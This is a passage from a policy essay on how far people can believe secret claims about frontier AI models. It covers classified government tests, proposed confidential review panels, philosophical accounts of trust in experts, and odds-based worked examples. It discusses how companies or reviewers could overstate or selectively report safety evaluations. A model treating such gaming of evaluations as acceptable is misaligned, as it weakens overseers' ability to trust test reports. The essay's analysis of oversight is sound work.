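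No independent panel appears to review either CAISI's classified tests or the NSA's, though this is hard to confirm because the testing framework itself is secret. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A panel could exist without having been disclosed, but it cannot reassure the public if the public doesn't know about it.

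CAISI's independence is also in doubt. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

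There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Taylor, who helped set up CAISI's predecessor, replies that the government develops its encryption standards in the open, and proposes a public set of AI tests alongside the classified one. The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing, because a good cipher stays secure after publication, while developers can train their models on published test questions. But the government could publish its general method without revealing the questions.

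### What changes between plutonium and AI

| | Plutonium pits | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Decades | About six months between models, by Taylor's estimate |
| Owner of the evidence | The government | Mostly private companies |
| Can reviewers repeat the main test? | No, because test explosions have stopped | Yes, if they have the model and enough computing power |
| Where the experts work | Weapons laboratories and universities | AI companies and universities, which employ many foreign nationals |

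Speed is the most obvious obstacle. JASON's review of plutonium took about two years from the first briefing to the last, while the executive order allows up to 30 days with a model. To meet that limit, the panel could follow the same sequence as JASON, first reviewing the test's tasks, scoring and threshold once a year, then checking only how the testers had applied the test to each new model.

An AI panel would have an advantage over JASON because it could often rerun a test within days and see whether the result changed. JASON could only recommend new experiments, and in 2019 it was still asking the laboratories to give aging studies more priority.

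### Choosing the members

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. A centre that relied on the Pentagon would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

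JASON's arrangement suggests a compromise. JASON has chosen its own members, while MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres, has provided its administration. A research centre could likewise provide the AI panel with secure rooms and engineers but leave the verdict to the panel. The National Academies, which also choose their own members, could pick the panel's first members, who could then choose their successors. Congress would need to fund the panel for several years at a time so that no agency could close it after an unwelcome finding. Fixed terms would reduce the risk of members growing too close to the officials they check.

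The panel would need statisticians, specialists in cyberattacks and biology, and people who know how to get the best performance from a model. Many of the last group work for AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that top researchers can earn at least five times what the government is allowed to pay, and that some own shares in private companies. People with a financial stake in a frontier developer should not vote on a model, but they could advise the panel on prompts and tools. The proposal for a NeurIPS panel includes a two-year ban on company funding, which would be a sensible minimum for voting members.

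US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, so a fully cleared panel would exclude many of the best AI researchers. But much of the evidence is commercially confidential rather than classified, so a foreign researcher could often read a company's transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, subject to the same kind of export rules that complicated the bird flu review. Foreign members could also criticise the design of the government's tests using harmless sample questions, while cleared members checked the real ones. The panel would have to disclose which members had seen which evidence, because a verdict from nine experts means less if only three saw the classified results.

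### Access and the right to order tests

The panel should be able to use the model and read the raw transcripts, because summaries can hide mistakes such as the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

The panel could check a random sample of transcripts instead of reading them all, but the panel, not the testers, would have to pick the sample. Suppose the testers have scored 1,000 transcripts, and the panel checks 59 of them and finds no scoring errors. If 5 per cent or more of all the scores were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5 per cent (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

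The panel needs the right to order new tests, such as a rerun with ten times the budget or with tools built by its own specialists, because checking the scores does not show whether the testers tried hard enough. The government would have to pay for the computing and leave enough of the 30 days to run these tests.

Under the current voluntary system, a company could refuse to give the panel access. CAISI could make access a standard term of its testing agreements, but a company that disliked the term might stop volunteering its models. Congress could remove that option by law, as the FRONTIER Act would for private verifiers.

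### The public statement

The panel's statement should be published within a fixed time, whatever the verdict. The agency could remove only classified facts, a rule that would have prevented NNSA from blacking out an unclassified summary. The panel could say whether the removals had changed the statement's meaning.

A useful statement could be very short, for example: "Nine members reviewed version 4.1 for 20 days and ordered two new tests. Three members saw the classified results. Seven members agree, with moderate confidence, that the model is below the threshold. Two disagree because the model was still improving when the budget ran out."

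An attacker would learn very little from this. Other readers would learn which version the verdict covers, how sure the panel was and where the evidence was weakest. They could also compare the statement with later events. If the same model crossed the threshold when another team gave it a larger budget, the public would know that two members had anticipated this. After several years of such statements, people could judge the panel partly by its record rather than only by its members' reputations.

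## When a claim that outsiders cannot repeat deserves belief

A panel for AI tests would need years to build a public record. Until someone has one, readers have to use other grounds to decide whether to believe a claim they cannot check, and the nine cases differ in how much information they provide for that decision.

| Case | Withheld evidence | Who could check it | What the checker could publish | Later confirmation or correction |
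|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview | Details of over 99 per cent of the flaws | Maintainers, and firms working for Anthropic | Maintainers published fixes; the firms' verdicts appeared in Anthropic's totals | Maintainers had patched 629 flaws found by Claude models by November; the firms upheld 56 per cent of "critical" ratings |
| Outside tests of Mythos Preview | AISI's test networks and run records | AISI | Scores and conclusions | A newer version of the model did better; AISI reported a set-up error in a later test |
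| Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons | Test questions and transcripts | Outside firms saw parts of the evidence | No known outside review of the whole verdict | None for the verdict; Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating because some filters had not run |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Redacted passages and supporting evidence | METR | Its conclusions, though Anthropic could veto three of the five reviews | METR found that Anthropic had misreported a staff survey |
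| METR's assessment of four companies | Internal models and company information | METR | Its conclusions freely, and company facts with permission | None known |
| Redesigned toxins | Protein sequences, screening results and code | Applicants approved by a committee | Findings, but perhaps not the sequences | Tests on harmless proteins suggested that many of the variants may not work |
| Conference papers on AI safety | Private prompts, code and data | Reviewers, or a proposed confidential panel | Reviews, or a short panel statement | None, because no conference has adopted the panel |
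| Bird flu papers | The methods at first, and an intelligence assessment throughout | A US government advisory board | Its advice and reasons | Journals published both papers; the assessment is still secret |
| Plutonium in nuclear weapons | Performance margins and uncertainties | JASON | Whatever its sponsor released | Later reviews again found no immediate danger, but described new aging effects |

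An entry of "none" in the last column does not show that a claim is true, because a false claim can also stay uncorrected if nobody has checked the underlying material. The errors in the table came to light because METR, AISI, Anthropic or a software maintainer had that material and looked at it.

### Hardwig on work that nobody can check alone

Scientists believe many things they have not checked. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational, because a person can have good reason to believe a claim by having good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. The first person's reasons are about the expert rather than the subject. For example, a patient can have good reason to believe a cardiologist after looking into the cardiologist's training, without learning anything about hearts.

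The evidence for a claim does not get stronger when more people hear that an expert has that evidence. Any chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence. If ten newspapers and a minister repeat that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold, all eleven may be relying on one team at one company.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 co-authors, who measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. William Bugg, a co-author, told Hardwig that making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the co-authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Other physicists would not repeat the work either, because scientists rerun an experiment only if it is important and "something seems fishy about it". Hardwig concludes that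 either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community can know something that no single member knows.

A company's weapons test usually lacks two safeguards that this experiment had. Bugg expected another group to produce a much better measurement within three years, so a serious error would probably have been found even though nobody planned to repeat the work. The 99 authors also came from universities and laboratories in several countries. The people who run a company's weapons test usually share an employer, and rivals cannot get the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Hardwig shows that it can be rational to believe a claim without seeing the evidence, but not that a particular company has earned that trust.

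Hardwig also argues that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the answer, lying, or covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments directly. Experts can't do this when the evidence is withheld. A virologist reading a system card can judge whether the method sounds sensible, but must rely, like any other reader, on the company's account of what the transcripts contain. So experts may also fairly ask one another who paid for a test and who gains from the result.

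### Goldman on choosing whom to believe

In later work Hardwig called this kind of trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson often has something to go on, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- how the experts argue for their views and answer their rivals
- how many other experts agree
- how other experts rate them, including through formal qualifications
- what interests or biases they have
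- how often they have been right before

A layperson usually cannot tell whether a technical argument is correct, but can notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other does not. Goldman considers this a real, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He warns that a quick, polished speaker can give the same impression.

Even a reader who knows nothing about software can assess the argument over Mythos Preview by noting which of the critics' questions Anthropic has answered. An answer that relies on secret evidence should count only if someone independent has seen that evidence, because a company could answer any objection that way.

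Goldman wrote about a layperson faced with two rival experts. When the evidence for a claim is withheld, there is often only one expert, because nobody else has the material needed to disagree. The first item on Goldman's list is then much less useful, and the others matter more.

### Can an uncheckable claim be science?

Karl Popper would say that a claim outsiders cannot repeat does not deserve belief. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, quoted in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he argues that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", who criticise one another freely and settle disputes by public experience, rather than from scientists trying to be fair. An experience is public, he writes, if "everybody who takes the trouble can repeat it", unlike private aesthetic or religious experience. On a strict reading, a secret weapons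 test counts as private, however carefully the testers ran it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly calls for several teams to routinely try to break each AI safety result, and for results to be treated as provisional until they survive. Its reason is that a false sense of security could be catastrophic.

Popper's test is too strict if "everybody" means every interested person, because the 99-author experiment would then fail it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), scientists check only some results by repeating them and accept many others. Claims that a result has failed to replicate also rest on trust.

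Under a looser version of Popper's requirement, a well-equipped rival need only be free to try to repeat the result. The physics experiment meets this standard, but a test with secret questions on an unreleased model does not. A confidential reviewer who is free to publish can provide some of the criticism Popper wanted, but not the repetition.

Popper's repeatability standard seems right for deciding what counts as an established scientific result, because other researchers will build on such a result without rechecking it. But it is a poor guide to what a person should believe. People who believed only what they could repeat would have to reject most of medicine and ignore truthful warnings whenever the proof was too dangerous to share.

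### Track record and the fear of being caught

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can judge that record because some claims that only experts can assess today become easy to check later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can assess it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check it by looking at the sky.

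Claims about software flaws often become checkable in this way, since a maintainer eventually confirms or rejects the flaw. A claim that a model cannot replace a weapons expert may never become checkable. Nothing in ordinary life would expose a mistake, and anyone who discovered one might be an attacker with reason to keep quiet. A company could build a good record on software while having none on biology. Expertise in one does not carry over to the other, so Anthropic's success in finding real flaws is only a weak reason to accept its verdict on Mythos 5.1. JASON's record on plutonium is more relevant to its later claims because JASON has kept returning to the same question.

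A company's track record is informative only if it includes the failures, because readers who see just the successes it chose to announce cannot work out how often it is right.

Another reason to believe people is that they would suffer if they were wrong. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists have a powerful incentive not to cheat because they depend on their reputations for grants and collaborators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this works only if cheats are likely to be caught, and soon enough to matter. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim to have found a link between the MMR vaccine and autism took 12 years to debunk.

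Suppose a company would gain $10 million by overstating a safety result and avoiding a delay, and would lose $200 million if anyone found out. Overstating pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the company. A reviewer with access to the logs could also deter it by raising the chance of exposure to 6 per cent.

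METR's review of the staff survey exposed the inaccurate sentence fairly quickly, about three months after Anthropic published it. Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's February error about its filters.

### "Too dangerous to release" as an advertisement

People tend to believe statements that harm the speaker. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as companies paying for studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, an unfavourable result from a company's own study deserves more attention than a favourable one.

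Some readers applied this reasoning to Mythos Preview. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip argues that a company that spends more than $1 billion training a model cannot earn that money back by keeping the model off the market. Anthropic faces fierce competition, so foxphilip doubts that it would give up the revenue just for publicity.

The cost is real, but a company that announces its model is too good at breaking into software also advertises to customers, investors and possible recruits that the model is exceptionally capable. The podcast host Wiblin assumes this in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* when he compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-5.5 finds severe flaws everywhere. Wiblin guesses from this that it is weaker than Mythos Preview, because in OpenAI's place he would have looked for such flaws "for marketing reasons".

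Anthropic also gave up only part of the model's value by restricting its release. Its Glasswing partners included some very large potential customers, and it later sold a general-release version of Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic lost more from the restriction than it gained from the attention. Even if it did, that would show only that Anthropic believed its claim, and it could still have sincerely overestimated the model.

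Some admissions are more plainly against the organisation's interest. AISI gained nothing obvious by reporting that it had misconfigured a test network, and Anthropic did not make its models look more impressive by disclosing that filters had been off for eleven months. An organisation can still gain a reputation for candour by admitting small faults, so an admission is stronger evidence when it does more harm to the organisation making it.

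OpenAI had made a similar announcement seven years earlier. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version immediately and larger ones over the following months. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release brought GPT-2 far more attention than language models usually got at the time.

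In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected a similar set from the web. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Gokaslan and Cohen replicated the capability OpenAI had described. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on several standard tests, so the capability was real and other people could obtain it cheaply. They did not test OpenAI's claim about danger. The lack of misuse counts against the more alarming predictions, but it could also mean that people who wanted to spread false news already had cheaper ways to do it.

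GPT-2 is a good reason not to treat withholding as proof of danger, but a weaker reason to dismiss Mythos Preview. OpenAI had only a worry about what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic published working exploits, and maintainers have since patched hundreds of flaws that its models found. The two models also differ in how much a delay could help. Somebody rebuilt GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI withheld it. A delay of a few months can be very useful if software companies use it to fix flaws, but there was no comparable way to protect the public from misleading text.

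### Agreement that adds nothing

Several people agreeing may be no better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and that another expert, Y, then agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

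If Y always agrees with X, Y's agreement adds no evidence for X's claim, because Y would agree with probability 1 whether the claim was true or false. The same is true if Y copies X 40 per cent of the time without regard to the truth. Y can add evidence by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and being ready to reject them if they are bad.

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, so its agreement with Anthropic was strong evidence for the company's claims. Wiblin describes AISI's results as broadly consistent with those claims but more measured. The blogger foxphilip also cites concern from Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve. Powell may have been relying on what Anthropic and others had told him, in which case his concern is not separate confirmation.

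Wiblin says that many of the banks, governments and software firms that received more information than the public seemed to act as if Anthropic was right. He says they might have been bound by confidentiality, wanted to stay on good terms with the company, or seen that the claims were true. Organisations that ran the model on their own code could have discovered that Anthropic was wrong, so their agreement is stronger evidence than that of organisations that only attended a briefing.

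The bird flu board is a less obvious example. Its 12 to 6 vote reflected many separate judgements about the science, but its members relied heavily on the same secret briefing to assess the risk of misuse. That briefing could have misled all of them at once, so the twelve votes added little evidence about the risk beyond the briefing itself.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add something if they are good at choosing whom to follow. If a security agency that knows the field accepted Anthropic's account over the sceptics' without running its own test, that choice would be some evidence for the claim. This fits Goldman's inequality, because such an agency would be more likely to agree if the claim were true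 than if it were false. Real followers are probably less blind than the guru's, but a reader still needs some reason to think that they chose carefully.

### Samples and promises

When an independent person checks a few of thousands of secret findings, readers can learn something about the rest. How much they learn depends mostly on who picks the sample. Anthropic chose the 198 reports that its contractors reviewed, so readers could learn little from them about the others.

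Committing in advance, such as by publishing hashes or setting a threshold before a test, stops a company from changing its claim to suit the result. Wiblin thinks Anthropic's hashes suggest confidence, since the company would lose credibility if it could not produce the documents. That is reasonable, but the risk to a company's credibility depends on people noticing if it never releases the documents behind its hashes.

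### The reasoning in odds

Odds make it easier to see how much each of these checks is worth. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that a claim is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75 per cent. To account for new evidence, a reader multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a model has a dangerous ability. The company would report the ability with probability 0.9 if the model had it and 0.3 if it did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds are 3 to 1 after the report.

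An outside reviewer then endorses the report. This reviewer endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, so the endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. The odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

Now suppose the company can quietly try up to three such reviewers and publish any one endorsement. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one reviewer endorses it is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. If the claim is false, the chance is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The ratio of these chances falls from 9 to about 3.7, and the odds that the claim is true are only about 11 to 1, even though the reviewers are as good as before and the published endorsement reads the same.

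| What readers learn after the company's report | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The company's only reviewer endorses it | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| One reviewer endorses it, and the company may have tried up to three | About 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Three reviewers looked, one endorsed it and two refused | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A reviewer repeats the company's view without checking | 3 to 1 | 75% |

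The fourth row shows why refusals should be public. Each refusal has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so two of them more than cancel one endorsement. A company that can hide refusals can make a probably false claim look well supported. A rule that lets companies leave an assessment silently, as METR's did, creates some of the same risk.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies report false claims or how often reviewers endorse them. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks are independent, given whether the claim is true. The reviewer must therefore endorse only 10 per cent of the false claims that the company makes. If the company and the reviewer use the same faulty data, and the reviewer therefore endorses 60 per cent of those claims, the ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and the odds reach only 4.5 to 1.

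A small random sample of a company's secret findings can be stronger evidence than an endorsement. Suppose readers think it equally likely that 90 per cent or 60 per cent of the findings are real. An independent expert draws 20 at random and finds that 18 are real. This result is about 92 times as likely if the true share is 90 per cent as if it is 60 per cent, because (0.9 / 0.6)^18 × (0.1 / 0.4)^2 ≈ 92. If the company had picked the 20, the ratio might be close to 1, since it could probably have found 18 real ones in either case.

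The starting odds matter too. A reader who began at 1 to 9 because the claim was surprising would reach only 3 to 1 after the report and the single endorsement. Reasonable people can therefore read the same review and disagree about whether to believe the claim.

### Acting on a claim and accepting it

People often act on claims they do not believe. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, uses this to answer Hardwig. He defines trusting people as assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, and relying on them as assuming only that they can give well-founded reports and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on the best hitters even though they miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker may follow directions from someone who is unsure of the way, and then ask the next person too.

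Machery writes about scientists who work together, but officials can treat a company's warning the way the hiker treats the directions. They can act on it for now while they look for someone else to ask.

Acting on a claim of danger can make sense even when the claim is unlikely to be true. Suppose that delaying a model costs $200 million and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $10 billion of harm, all of which the delay would prevent. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million. The unreviewed report in the example raised the chance to 75 per cent, or to 25 per cent for the sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9. Either figure justifies the delay, although neither is high enough to call the danger established.

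The same costs make it much harder to justify relying on a reassurance. Suppose the company reports that the model is safe. If this report and one endorsement bring the odds of safety to 27 to 1, the model still has about a 3.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, which gives an expected loss of some $360 million. Delay is still cheaper than release, and would remain so until the odds of safety passed 49 to 1.

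How much evidence is enough depends partly on what happens if the answer is wrong, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk. Torsten Wilholt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, adds that anyone who relies on a study also relies on how the researchers weighed the possible errors. A needless delay hurts an AI company straight away, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Even an honest company might therefore accept less evidence of safety than the public would want. It could reduce this problem by stating what chance of error it considered acceptable.

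If officials acted on every secret claim that warned of a large enough loss, a company could use warnings to hold back its rivals. Any precaution they take should therefore depend on how plausible the claim is, and it should expire unless new evidence supports it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar limit for audit findings, a "validity period" after which a finding no longer counts as current unless someone has checked it again.

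Deciding whether to release a model raises a similar issue. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals and regulators let surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying instead on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper calls for similar arrangements for each use of AI in fields such as medicine and credit, and would not let strong test results make up for a missing safeguard. Follow-up is often missing in practice. The paper cites a review in which only 9 per cent of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

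Their approach works when somebody can notice harm and stop it. It works less well for a model that could help cause a pandemic, or one whose weights anyone can download, because withdrawing permission after release would achieve little. Releasing such models requires better evidence beforehand.

### How strong a claim the evidence can support

The weakest useful claim is that there is reason to take precautions. A credible source with relevant expertise can support this claim without an outside check, provided the precautions are proportionate and easy to reverse. Anthropic's announcement in April, for example, gave software companies good reason to search their code more carefully, whether or not they believed the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws.

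A qualified finding needs an independent person who has seen the raw evidence, could have rejected the claim and was free to say so. It also has to state its limits. AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview fits this description because AISI limited it to weakly defended networks. People tend to drop such limits when they repeat a finding. In April, Wiblin described the model as one that "can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, explaining that a model might find major flaws in every system and still be unable to combine enough of them to break in. He still believed that AI had become a very serious computer security issue that required a major response. That broader view needed much less evidence than the line he withdrew, only enough to justify precaution.

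To count as established, a result has to survive attempts to refute it by people the claimant did not choose. For most claims whose evidence is withheld, those attempts will have to wait until the evidence is safe to publish. The alternative, an audit at the top of the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, is not yet feasible.

The claims in one announcement can differ in how well they are supported. The FreeBSD flaw is established because any specialist can test it, but outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for how the model found and exploited it.
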